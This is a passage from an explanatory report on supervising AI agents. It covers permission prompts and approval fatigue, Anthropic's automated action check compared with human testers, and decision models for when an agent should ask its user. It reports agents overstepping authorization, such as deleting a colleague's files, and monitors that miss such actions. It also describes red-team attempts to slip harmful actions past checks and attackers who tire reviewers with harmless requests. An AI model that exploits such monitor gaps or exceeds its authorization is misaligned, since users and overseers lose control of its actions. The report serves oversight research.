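Whether that is reasonable depends on how often the agent is wrong and how much harm a mistake does. Suppose one prompt in 200 comes just before an error, and checking a prompt properly takes ten seconds. The user would then spend about 33 minutes checking for each error caught, which is worthwhile if the error would send $480 to a thief but not if it would put the wrong brand of rice in a grocery order. In OpenAI's early trial of Operator without safeguards, 5 tasks in 100 went seriously wrong, so checking its prompts would have been far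 more worthwhile than checking the average certificate warning. Each check becomes less worthwhile as agents make fewer mistakes, but a user who has stopped checking small purchases may well approve a large one just as quickly.

Browsers could show fewer prompts by remembering users' earlier decisions, but browser makers have disagreed about how long to remember them. *A Week to Remember* (Weinberger, 2016) found four different policies among eight major browsers and tested six policies in a field experiment lasting several months. Users trust a browser less when it repeats a warning they believe is a false alarm, but remembering their decision forever could make one mistake permanent.

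Agents could use a compromise like Firefox's, which remembered a user's approval of a particular certificate on a particular site and warned again if the site presented a different faulty certificate. An agent could likewise remember that its user had approved payments to Harlow Plumbing at one account number, and ask again if the number changed. The new prompt should also look different from the old one, so that the user notices the unfamiliar account number on an otherwise ordinary invoice. Vance and colleagues recommend changing a warning's appearance to draw attention to new information in a familiar message.

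## Anthropic's test of permission prompts against an automated check

A permission prompt asks the user to approve one action just before it runs. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, long showed these prompts by default before running a command or changing a file. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced most of them on its Pro, Max and Team plans with auto mode, a setting in which a separate model checks actions automatically. Auto-review in OpenAI's dots is similar. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) relies mainly on an experiment that tested 1,053 people and the automated check on the same dangerous commands.

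### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it didn't run anything dangerous.

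The testers stopped the command in 143 of 1,053 sessions, a catch rate (the share of dangerous actions stopped) of 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the check alone stopped 800 commands and the testers alone stopped 6. The other figures in the table follow from these by subtraction.

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
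|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If the testers had reviewed every prompt in addition to the automated check, the total caught would have risen only from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. Even if each tester had answered just 20 prompts, those six extra catches would have required about 21,000 decisions.

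Adding a human reviewer to the automated check helped less than people's 13.6% catch rate would suggest. People stopped 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% (6 of 116) of those it allowed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, people would have stopped about 16 of those 116. Some dangerous commands were probably hard for both people and the check to detect.

People also stopped a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. This looks like habituation, but some of the fall may come from which testers reached 50 prompts. Testers who approve everything quickly get through more prompts, so careless people may be overrepresented in that group.

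Habituation within the session can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start. They may have brought the habit of clicking "yes" from their regular work. Some may not have understood the command, and others may have seen no reason to protect a test machine. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, just as click-through rates couldn't show why people clicked through browser warnings.

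### Which questions people consider

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) put the figure at 93% in March. A high approval rate proves little by itself, because most commands a coding agent proposes are safe. If one command in 200 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of all commands.

After 50 prompts, testers caught only 5% of dangerous commands. Users reject about 3% of prompts of all kinds, so if the testers were like ordinary users, they were by then hardly more likely to refuse a dangerous command than a routine one.

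Users respond very differently to the plans that Claude Code can draft before it changes anything, rejecting 39% of them. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a user who turns down a plan picks "No, keep planning" and tells Claude what to change. Many rejections are probably requests to do the work another way, not judgments that the plan is dangerous.

The rejections still suggest that people read plans. A plan arrives before the work starts, when the user is thinking about the task, and it describes the work in ordinary words. The user is also well placed to judge whether the plan is what they want. A permission prompt interrupts the user in the middle of something else, and many users can't tell whether the command it shows is safe. The comparison is biased because people who ask for a plan have already decided to spend time on one. But the developers whom Dhanorkar and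 colleagues interviewed also put effort into planning and hardly watched the agent work. Experiments on live websites have tested whether approving a plan also prevents harm.

Many users were already avoiding permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic found that 5% allowed any command and another 43% had rules almost as broad. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Nobody was reviewing routine commands in those sessions, so even a mediocre automated check would have been an improvement.

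### How the check decides

Claude Code first applies any rules the user has written. It then allows actions that only read files, along with most edits inside the project folder. Everything else, such as shell commands and web requests, goes to the check. Auto mode suspends the user's broadest "allow" rules, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the check.

The check receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for a bad action. It also removes the contents of files and web pages that the agent has read, so that a prompt injection can't reach the check directly. Separate classifiers scan that content.

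The check works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans toward blocking. If it flags an action, the model reviews the same material again, reasoning through it before deciding. In tests that Anthropic published in March, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the second cut this to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped what an employee wanted, adding the second stage raised the share that got through from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true rate with both stages could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

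In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected that the action was dangerous but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. In one example, the user had said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code), and the check treated this as permission to overwrite the history of the shared copy. Anthropic tried rewriting the check's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It acknowledges that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

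When the check blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and permission prompts return. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action in the prompt. The user can also open a list of recently blocked actions and approve one. When nobody is present to answer, Anthropic has Claude keep working without the blocked action.

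Users can restore some prompts by writing an "ask" rule, such as one covering every upload to a shared code repository, which forces a prompt even in auto mode. The check also applies limits that the user states in conversation, such as "don't push", but Claude Code doesn't store these as rules. When Claude Code condenses a long conversation, the message that set the limit can disappear. Anthropic recommends a written "deny" rule for anything that must never happen.

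The fallback to prompts happens only if the check blocks something. If the check wrongly allows an action, the user isn't notified unless a written rule or another safeguard catches it. Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working instead of stopping to ask clarifying questions, so the user may have fewer chances to correct a misunderstanding as well as fewer commands to approve.

### From the terminal to the browser

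Anthropic first offered auto mode as a research preview to customers on the Team plan (*Auto mode for Claude Code*). It became the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14, as Hall (2026) reported in *PSA*. By December, Anthropic had made it the starting mode for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor, regardless of plan.

The same check now covers Claude in Chrome, a browser extension that lets Claude click, type and fill in forms using the user's existing logins. Anthropic announced its full release in August 2026 in *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. The check compares actions, such as opening a new website or entering text, with what the user asked for, and blocks those that don't match. Users can switch it off and approve actions themselves. On October 22, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in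 most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

Some limits in the browser don't depend on the check. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* prohibits Claude from making purchases, creating accounts or permanently deleting emails and files in any mode. Claude must also get explicit permission before entering sensitive information into a website. Claude therefore couldn't pay the plumber's invoice, but it might well tell the plumber that payment was on its way. Sending a message is on neither list, so in auto mode the decision may fall to the check.

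For work involving money, messages sent in the user's name or important files, Anthropic advises users to supervise Claude and review what it does, or to go back to approving each action. This is reasonable advice for users who will pay attention, but the company's own experiment gives little reason to expect that most will.

Claude in Chrome has also moved away from plans. In the extension's older side panel, users who choose manual approval first see a plan that shows which websites Claude will visit and how it will approach the task. Claude needs permission to depart from the plan. In the newer panel, Claude may ask a question or two and then, under manual approval, asks before each action. If browser users behave like Claude Code users, the newer design drops plan approval, the request they are most likely to consider, and keeps the requests to approve single actions, which they almost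 always grant.

### How strong Anthropic's evidence is

Anthropic tested its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. But it published the counts, and the gap between 143 and 937 is far too large to be chance. In a blog post on the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests don't produce safe behavior, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past the check and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

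The test may underestimate how often people catch dangerous commands. The testers had no files of their own at risk, and a person whose only copy of a project was on the machine might have read more carefully. The testers also had no instructions about which commands to refuse. The students in the app store experiment by Vance and colleagues were told which apps to refuse, and at first they rejected 87% of them. The 13.6% catch rate is good evidence that people approve dangerous commands when nobody has told them what to look for, but weaker evidence of how well a motivated and informed reviewer could do.

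The experiment also leaves out false alarms, which are harmless commands that the check blocks. A check that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053, so the catch rate alone means little. Anthropic's 0.4% figure for false alarms comes from its employees' work in March, not from these sessions. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions since mid-May have included a block, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of those blocks were correct.

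The results are even harder to apply to browsers, because a shell command usually names what it will delete or send, but a click doesn't. Anthropic says that Claude in Chrome uses the same mechanism as Claude Code, where the check doesn't receive what the agent has read. Anthropic doesn't explain in its announcement how the browser version identifies what the agent is clicking. The 89% catch rate is for coding commands, and the rate for clicks could be quite different.

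Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, on the level of deleting rows from a company's live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

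This comparison is weaker than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in experience or in the work they were doing. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report what share of sessions in each mode its systems flagged. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions in each mode, and the systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 300 auto mode sessions. Serious harm would have occurred in about six manual sessions and seven auto mode sessions, and auto mode's apparent advantage would be gone. Such a difference in flagging is possible because auto mode sessions can run longer, which gives the safety systems more to flag. The grading model may also have made mistakes.

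Outside companies ran the security tests for Anthropic. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tried to get harmful actions past the check. After Anthropic strengthened the check, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt injection attempts, and none succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, running with its own automated check, which OpenAI has since updated.

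The zero success rate is mostly due to the Claude models themselves. When Trajectory Labs ran Anthropic's latest models without the check, an average of only 0.09% of attacks succeeded. Anthropic used stronger attacks in its own browser tests, and the safeguards made more difference there. Adding them cut the success rate against Claude Opus 5 from 3.8% to zero. With the safeguards on, 0.3% of attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5. These are good results against attacks known at the time, but attackers will keep looking for new ones.

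### What only the user knows

A safe action can still be a mistake. For example, a user might ask an agent to forward the plumber's invoices to Sam when the address book contains two people called Sam. The automated check wouldn't flag sending them to either one as harmful, but the user would immediately notice the wrong surname if the agent asked before sending.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that auto mode missed 81% of unauthorized actions when requests were deliberately ambiguous. In November, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested newer versions of three coding agents on the same 128 tasks. Claude Code's check allowed 13 of 24 unauthorized actions (54%) and blocked 37% of authorized ones. The checks in Codex and Qwen Code missed 93% and 80% of unauthorized actions,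 respectively. There was no clear evidence that any of the three checks could tell authorized actions from unauthorized ones.

The main reason was missing information. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of project tickets. The answer key allows deleting only the user's own files, but the request doesn't include that limit. The agent proposes to delete a colleague's files as well, and the check approves. Across the three agents, 132 of the 143 unauthorized actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read, so even an excellent reviewer with the same information would have had to guess.

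Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request saying what the agent was allowed to touch, and had the checks judge the same actions again. Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67% to 8%, and its rate of blocking authorized actions fell from 42% to 2%. The starting figures differ from the first run because the check's decisions on ambiguous requests varied between runs. In three passes over the same 24 actions, it missed 13, 10 and 16. Switching to a stronger model didn't reliably help.

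These miss rates are compatible with Anthropic's 89%, because its testers saw clearly dangerous commands, while Yang and colleagues used ordinary-looking commands aimed at the wrong target. Their tasks were ambiguous by design, so the miss rates don't measure how often auto mode fails in daily use, and 24 actions is a small sample.

Asking the user would not necessarily solve the problem. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions or adding $12 travel insurance. Each permission prompt described the action in plain language.

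People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones, far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. Plain wording may partly explain the difference, but the participants also saw only 18 prompts and faced a different kind of judgment. In a second group, a model approved some actions automatically and sent the rest to the user. It sent all seven unrequested actions to users, who approved 46% of them, so any mistakes with those actions were made by the users, not the model.

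Some of those approvals may have been sensible. Yan counted an action as overreach if the task didn't call for it, but a participant might have wanted the insurance. In the same group, 84% agreed to let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which few people would object to. Permanently deleting an old work timesheet, which 36% allowed, is harder to defend. Nobody's real money or files were at risk here either.

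A third group wrote standing rules before the day began, much as the owners of OpenAI's dots can. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, including spending money and deleting things. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which put off most of the decisions. When the prompts came, they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions, and their overall blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people who had to approve everything. Yan's experiment doesn't show why they were more lenient. Writing the rules may have made them feel that they had already been careful. Participants in all three groups reported a high degree of control, so feeling in control was a poor guide to how much they had stopped.

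The best argument for the automated check is that it replaces a reviewer who, in practice, has already answered 50 prompts and has other work to do. The check caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers, and it would be as thorough on the thousandth command as on the first. Many users had already switched their prompts off. For obvious dangers in coding, the evidence strongly favors the check, and adding a tired person as a second reviewer would provide almost no extra protection.

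The best argument for keeping the user involved is that even a perfectly reliable check can't apply a fact it was never given. Only the user can say which Sam was meant or whose files the agent may delete. That is a reason to get this information early, when people seem to pay attention, and let the check enforce it. When Yang and colleagues ran the tasks again with the limits stated at the start, none of the three agents proposed an unauthorized action, and the share of Claude Code's tasks that ended in the right state rose from 25% to 94%. But the researchers had taken those limits from the answer key. A real user would have to supply them and could leave some out, for example by omitting Sam's surname after forgetting that there are two Sams.

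## A model of when an agent should stop and ask

Whether an agent's question is worth asking depends on how likely the agent is to be wrong, how serious the mistake would be, and whether the user would notice it.

### The value of one question

Suppose an agent is about to pay a bill. Call the chance that the payment is wrong p, and the loss if it goes through L. If the agent pays without asking, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks first, the user stops some share d of the wrong payments (the catch rate), which cuts the expected loss by p × d × L. The interruption costs the user c, so asking is worthwhile when

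p × d × L > c

For a $200 payment with a 2% chance of being wrong, the expected loss, p × L, is $4, so a prompt would be worth $4 to a user who caught every mistake. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, and at that rate the prompt is worth $0.54. If an interruption costs $0.50, asking is barely worthwhile. After 50 prompts the testers caught about 5%, which would make the same prompt worth $0.20, less than the interruption costs, even though the payment is as risky as before.

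At a catch rate of 5%, this prompt is worth showing only when more than $500 is at stake. At about 60%, the rate Yan found with plainly worded prompts, the threshold falls to $42. Both rates come from other kinds of mistakes, so the dollar amounts are only illustrative, but they suggest how much a clearer prompt could help.

The underlying idea dates from Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, which worked out when a program should act, ask or do nothing. Its example was LookOut, which read a Microsoft Outlook user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut did nothing if the probability was low, asked if it was in between, and filled in an appointment if it was high. A needless question usually annoys people less than an unwanted action, but when people want the action, they would rather not be asked first. Horvitz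 compared the expected value of the three options at each probability, which gave one threshold for asking and a higher one for acting. Users could also set both thresholds themselves.

Horvitz's calculation has no separate term for the catch rate. LookOut hardly needed one, because people know whether they want to schedule a meeting. They may not know whether an account number is right. To see how much this matters, suppose that a correctly paid bill is worth $5 to the user, and that the agent can also leave the bill unpaid at no cost. With L at $200 and c at $0.50 as before, the best option depends on the chance of error as follows:

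| User's catch rate | Pay without asking | Ask first | Leave the bill unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Below 0.3% | 0.3% to 18% | Above 18% |
| 13.6% | Below 1.8% | 1.8% to 2.5% | Above 2.5% |
| 5% | Below 2.4% | Never | Above 2.4% |

Asking is the best choice across a wide range of risks if the user is attentive, but if the user is very inattentive, the agent should either pay the bill or leave it for the user to pay.

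The cost of an interruption changes during the day. *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption* (Horvitz and Apacible, 2003) describes software that estimates this cost in dollars. Users say how much they would pay to avoid an interruption in different states, and the software infers their current state from their computer activity, their calendar, a camera and a microphone. If a user would pay $0.25 to avoid a question while idle and $4 while concentrating, and there is a 20% chance that they are concentrating, the expected cost is $1. An agent with a question worth $0.54 should then wait for a better moment, if the payment can be delayed.

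These estimates were often wrong. Models trained on about five hours of a person's own data correctly classified the cost as low, medium or high 73% of the time for one person and 64% for another. With computer activity alone, accuracy fell to 64% and 60%. Each person's model performed poorly on the other person's data, so a new user's agent might start with poor estimates.

The decision rule is also less reliable against an attacker, because it treats mistakes as accidents. Someone who plants a false account number in an invoice will try to make the payment look routine. The agent may then estimate that p is close to zero and skip the question when the user most needs it.

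### How far apart to space routine checks

Many steps are harmless on their own but can spoil the steps that follow. An agent shopping for a decorating job might choose the wrong paint early on, then pick a primer and brushes to suit it. If the user looks only at the end, the agent may have to redo most of the work, but checking every step could take the user as much effort as doing the shopping themselves.

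Suppose each step takes t seconds and goes wrong with probability q. A check takes c seconds, so c is still the cost of asking, but now in time. If the user checks every n steps, checking adds c/n seconds per step. A mistake falls about halfway through a stretch on average, so the agent has to redo about n/2 steps, which takes nt/2 seconds. This happens with probability q at each step, so redoing work adds qnt/2 seconds per step. The total is

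c/n + qnt/2

Longer stretches reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest when the terms are equal, at n = √(2c/(qt)).

If a check takes 10 seconds, a step takes 5 seconds and each step has a 2% chance of error, it is best to check about every 14 steps. Checks and repeated work then add about 1.4 seconds per step, compared with 10 seconds if the user checks every step and 2.7 if they check every 50. Checking at any interval from 10 to 20 steps adds at most 1.5 seconds per step, so a developer needs only a rough estimate of the error rate.

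Engineers use the same formula to decide how often a supercomputer should save its work. *A survey on checkpointing strategies* (Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues) calls it the Young/Daly formula and gives it as √(2μC), where μ is the average time between failures and C is the time each save takes. The agent in the example makes a mistake every 250 seconds on average, so the formula gives about 71 seconds of work between checks, or 14 steps, as before.

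The result assumes that the user finds the first wrong step and has the agent redo the work only from there. If the user can tell only that something has gone wrong, the agent has to redo every step since the last check. The 2 then drops out of the formula, and the best spacing falls to 10 steps. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues derive this version for silent errors, which corrupt a calculation without stopping it and go unnoticed until the next check.

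A user who approves a stretch of work containing a mistake creates a worse problem, because later corrections start from work that is already wrong. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) analyzes a similar case in which a computer keeps only its last few saved states. If an error goes unnoticed for too long, every saved state contains it, and the work has to start again from the beginning. The paper proposes verifying the work just before saving it, but this guarantees a clean state only if the verification is reliable, so a tired user's approval can't guarantee one.

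The formula also counts only time, as if the agent could fix every mistake by redoing the work. If the agent pays a bill at the ninth step and the user checks after the fourteenth, the money is already gone. An irreversible step therefore needs its own check just before it runs, however recently the user last checked. Because the size of the possible loss matters here, the developer should use the first rule to decide which of these steps justify a prompt. If the prompt also shows the work leading up to the step, it can replace the next routine check.

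### A more detailed model and a test with users

The square-root formula treats all steps alike. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a model in which each step can have its own error rate and timings. They first watched eight people supervise three real agents on five tasks, including travel planning and copying invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven of the eight disliked having to wait until the end to check. Six said they were still unsure when to look, even though they could take control.

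Most participants followed a Confirmation-Diagnosis-Correction-Redo pattern when dealing with errors. The user first compares the final screenshot with what they expected. If it looks wrong, they review the steps from the beginning until they find the first mistake. They then tell the agent how to fix it and wait while the agent repeats the work from that point.

The pattern did not hold when users couldn't recognize a mistake. In 5 of the 40 trials, participants failed to identify an error. In two of these, both hotel bookings, the agent had picked a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links, which is arguably not an error. The most common error was a mismatch between the agent's description of a step and what it had done. In one case, the agent's list of actions gave July 4 as the start date, while the screenshot showed July 9.

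The model works backwards from the end of the task to place checks where they minimize the expected total time. In a 16-step simulation, it placed more checks around a group of four unreliable steps. When every step was at most 70% reliable, it placed a check after almost every step, and when every step was 99% reliable, it kept only the check at the end. The two models give similar results when the steps are alike. In the simulation's basic setup, a check took 10 seconds, each step had a 9% chance of error, and reviewing and redoing a step took 13 seconds in total. With t set to 13 seconds, the square-root formula gives a check about every four steps.

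A developer could estimate each step's reliability from benchmarks and then update it from experience. Zhou and colleagues suggest a standard method that, in effect, keeps a running count of successes and failures. An agent that starts with nine successes and one failure has an estimated reliability of 90%, and ten more successes raise this to 95%. The agent would ask less often as its record improved, though a redesigned website could make the old record misleading.

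To test the model, the researchers recruited 48 people from a university community to supervise a simulated agent. The agent bought items from a list, edited images and played the cooking game Overcooked, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Participants supervised each kind of task twice, once with checks scheduled by the model and once with a single check at the end. Both versions contained an error in the same place. Each person also did one extra trial with no error, so that they wouldn't expect one every time.

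With the model's checks, tasks took an average of 229 seconds instead of 265, a saving of 13.5%. Tasks with an early error took about 29% less time, those with an error in the middle took almost the same time, and those with a late error took 4.5% longer. Each check was also 38% quicker, probably because users had fewer steps to think about. In a follow-up survey, 39 of the 48 users preferred the intermediate checks, and 77% disagreed that the checks disrupted the flow of the task.

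This is good evidence that people don't mind a few well-placed checks, but the time saving is harder to interpret. About 78% of the measured time was the agent's working time, which the researchers had fixed in advance. Participants may not have actually waited through all of it, because the six paired trials would take nearly 25 minutes at the reported average, while sessions lasted about 15. The study also used an agent that never asks before the end as its comparison, whereas OpenAI's agents were already asking before consequential actions. Six of the seven trials contained an error, so participants had far more reason to stay alert than someone whose agent is nearly always right.

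The simulated agent made a mistake on 7% to 12.5% of steps, a range based on agents from 2025. With more reliable agents, the fastest approach would involve fewer checks, and perhaps none before the end. But mistakes could still be serious, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that future work explore mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy.

### When more prompts make users less safe

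The calculations so far use a fixed catch rate, but each prompt may lower the rate for the next. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) calls this approval fatigue and criticizes developers for judging agents mainly by results such as speed and accuracy, as if human oversight were a separate matter.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated the effect using 125 actions that a coding agent might take, 83 of them risky enough to need approval or blocking. A program scored each action's risk and sent those above a chosen level to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer caught every dangerous action up to a certain number of reviews, the reviewer's capacity. After that, the catch rate fell by two percentage points with each further review until it reached 20%.

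| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions reviewed at the safest setting | Dangerous actions that got through at that setting | Dangerous actions that got through when the reviewer saw everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, sending every action to the reviewer let more dangerous actions through than sending about two thirds of them, because the reviewer was exhausted by the time the dangerous ones arrived. When the program sent too few, it allowed dangerous actions itself.

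As Turan acknowledges, this result follows from the assumption about how reviewers tire, and no people took part. The simulation also assumes that people review better than they did in Anthropic's test. Its reviewer caught 20% of dangerous actions even when exhausted, while Anthropic's testers caught about 17% early in a session. The simulation gives good reason to think that reviewing everything can backfire, but developers can't use it to determine what share of actions to send for review.

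An attacker could also tire the reviewer on purpose by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In the simulation, a program that sent 88% of routine actions for review let the malicious action through 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones. A program that sent 26% blocked it every time until there were about 100 harmless ones, after which some attacks succeeded.

The decision rule can account for fatigue by adding to c the amount by which one more prompt reduces the value of later ones. The catch rate of Anthropic's testers fell by about 12 percentage points over 50 prompts, or 0.24 points per prompt. If a session has 20 more prompts, each about a $200 payment with a 2% chance of error, one extra prompt now reduces their total value by about $0.19. The cost of asking is then $0.69, so the prompt worth $0.54 is no longer worth showing, even to a fairly fresh user. This may overstate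 the effect, since fatigue may not explain all of the fall in the catch rate.

### What users want to be asked about

People may not agree on which actions are risky enough to need a prompt. When Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, the pragmatic one called 87 of the 125 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. Human reviewers might agree more or less than the simulated ones, but a single value of L is unlikely to suit everyone.

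In the study by Cheng and colleagues, 20 participants supervised a researcher posing as a web agent. Most of their answers about what they would want from an agent fit the decision rule. One expected people to let an agent pay for pizza once it had proved itself, but to hesitate over larger purchases, where L is higher. Participants wanted the agent to ask before doing anything irreversible, and several also wanted it to ask before contacting another person. When the agent was about to start a voice call with customer service, one participant found this "a bit scary" and wanted the agent to ask first whether it was a good time.

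Participants also wanted the agent to ask when it was more likely to be wrong. Some were happy for it to guess between similar options, but not between two different products with the same name. One wanted it to go step by step when registering a bus card for the first time. The stakes were low, but the website was unfamiliar and the details had to be right. Others wanted to be told if the agent departed from an agreed plan, or to approve any new access, such as turning on the microphone.

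Participants also suggested that an agent could discuss low-risk choices with a user who was present, but make them alone and report back if the user was away. For risky actions, they wanted it to hand control back to the user, even if this meant waiting. In *Looks Fine to Me*, users of everyday AI tools similarly adjusted their oversight to the stakes, the time they had, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI.

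However, users can be too confident in an agent. One participant in the study by Zhou and colleagues wanted frequent checks for trip planning but only a final one for groceries, and many others also considered shopping trivial. Yet shopping had the highest error rate per step of the three tasks, so the model scheduled more checks than these users expected. Developers can ask users how much a mistake would matter to them and when they would rather not be interrupted, but would do better to estimate the chance of a mistake from records of how often the agent has failed.

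## Four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, compared

Even with a rule about when the agent should ask, there are several ways for it and the user to share the rest of the work. The user might agree on a plan with the agent at the start, approve every click, or hear nothing until the agent reaches something risky. Researchers had mostly studied these options as separate features, which made them hard to compare. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four designs in one experiment, in which 48 people supervised a computer-use agent on live websites.

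### What the user meets in each design

Chen and colleagues classify the designs by how they divide the work between user and agent and how closely they involve the user while the agent works. The table illustrates each design with a hotel booking, which was not one of the experiment's tasks.

| Design | When the user is involved | Booking a hotel |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts for risky actions | When the agent reaches an action that counts as risky | The first question may come at the payment page |
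| Approval of every action | Before each action | The user approves the search, each filter, the choice of hotel and the payment |
| Plan review with joint execution | Before the work starts, and again as user and agent carry out the plan together | The user can add "free cancellation only" before the agent opens the website |
| Combined plan and step views | While the agent works, with the plan and the single steps both in view | The user can see which part of the plan a click belongs to |

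The researchers planted problems in the tasks so that the agent would sometimes do something its user ought to stop. This let them measure how often a problematic action came up separately from how often the user managed to correct it once it was visible. A simple count of bad outcomes would combine the two.

### Plans prevented problems but did little to help users stop them

The two plan-based designs clearly reduced how often problematic actions occurred, compared with the other two. But their users were not clearly better at stopping a problematic action when they could see it.

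Prevention alone can still help a lot. Suppose users stop 30% of the problematic actions they see, whichever design they use. If such an action comes up in 90 of 100 tasks, 63 go ahead. If planning cuts that to 60 tasks, 42 go ahead. Without a plan, users would have to stop 53% of the problematic actions to get the same result, and nothing in the research on warnings or permission prompts suggests that this is easy.

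It makes sense that approving every action did not have this effect, because an approval prompt appears after the agent has chosen what to do. The prompt can block a bad choice but does little to keep the agent from making one. A plan comes earlier, so a user who adds "decline all extras" to the plan for a hotel booking has declined the breakfast package and travel insurance before the agent sees either. Similarly, coding agents stopped proposing unauthorized actions altogether when researchers added the limits of a task to the request.

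The number of problems in the experiment doesn't show how often they occur in everyday use, because Chen and colleagues set out to provoke them. The type of problem also varied together with the stakes, so if users stepped in more often on one task than on another, either could be the reason. And 48 people is a small group to spread over four designs, particularly for detecting differences in how well users intervened, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit of plans at that stage.

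Participants didn't rate any one design best on every subjective measure. The clearest differences were in trust, which depended on the context. A company that asked users which design they liked would therefore learn little about which one protects them.

### Seeing the risky step and taking it for routine

Users who let problematic actions through had often seen them but mistaken them for an ordinary part of the task. Chen and colleagues' qualitative findings suggest that the right controls were not enough unless users also recognized when their judgment was needed.

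This differs from habituation because the user may be paying close attention. They can watch an agent tick a box on a booking form without noticing that it gives the hotel permission to sell their contact details. A pause button doesn't help, since they have no reason to press it, and making the prompt flash or change color would help only if it also showed what was unusual about this box.

People are much more likely to notice an obvious failure. One person interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* said that an AI system had cited an article that did not exist, which "snapped me out of it" and reminded them to check things. Risky steps on a website rarely have this effect, because after the agent ticks a box, the next page loads and the task appears to be going well.

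The supervisor may also fall for the same tricks as the agent. *The Obvious Invisible Threat* (2025) describes tests of six agents and 39 people on web pages with planted threats to privacy and security. The agents were highly vulnerable, but the people fell for many of the threats too. A second reviewer adds most when the two reviewers make different mistakes, as the figures from Anthropic's experiment with testers and an automated check also suggest.

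Users can explicitly approve an action they never asked for. In Yan's experiment, 148 unrequested actions went ahead in the group that had written its own rules. Users personally approved 133 of them, and the other 15 ran automatically under a rule that allowed them. Some users may have wanted the extra action, but the approvals show that a refusal button does little to stop unrequested actions when the agent's request looks reasonable.

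### Can users tell a good plan from a bad one?

The benefit of plans in Chen and colleagues' experiment depends on the plan being sound or the user being able to repair it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people recruited online, who used an AI assistant for six simulated errands, such as paying a credit card bill, booking a flight and setting an alarm. Some could edit the plan before the assistant started, some could check and correct each action as the assistant worked, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

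The assistant ran on GPT-3.5, which was already an old model when the results came out, so its error rate is no guide to that of agents in late 2026. People's ability to judge a plan has probably changed much less than the models have.

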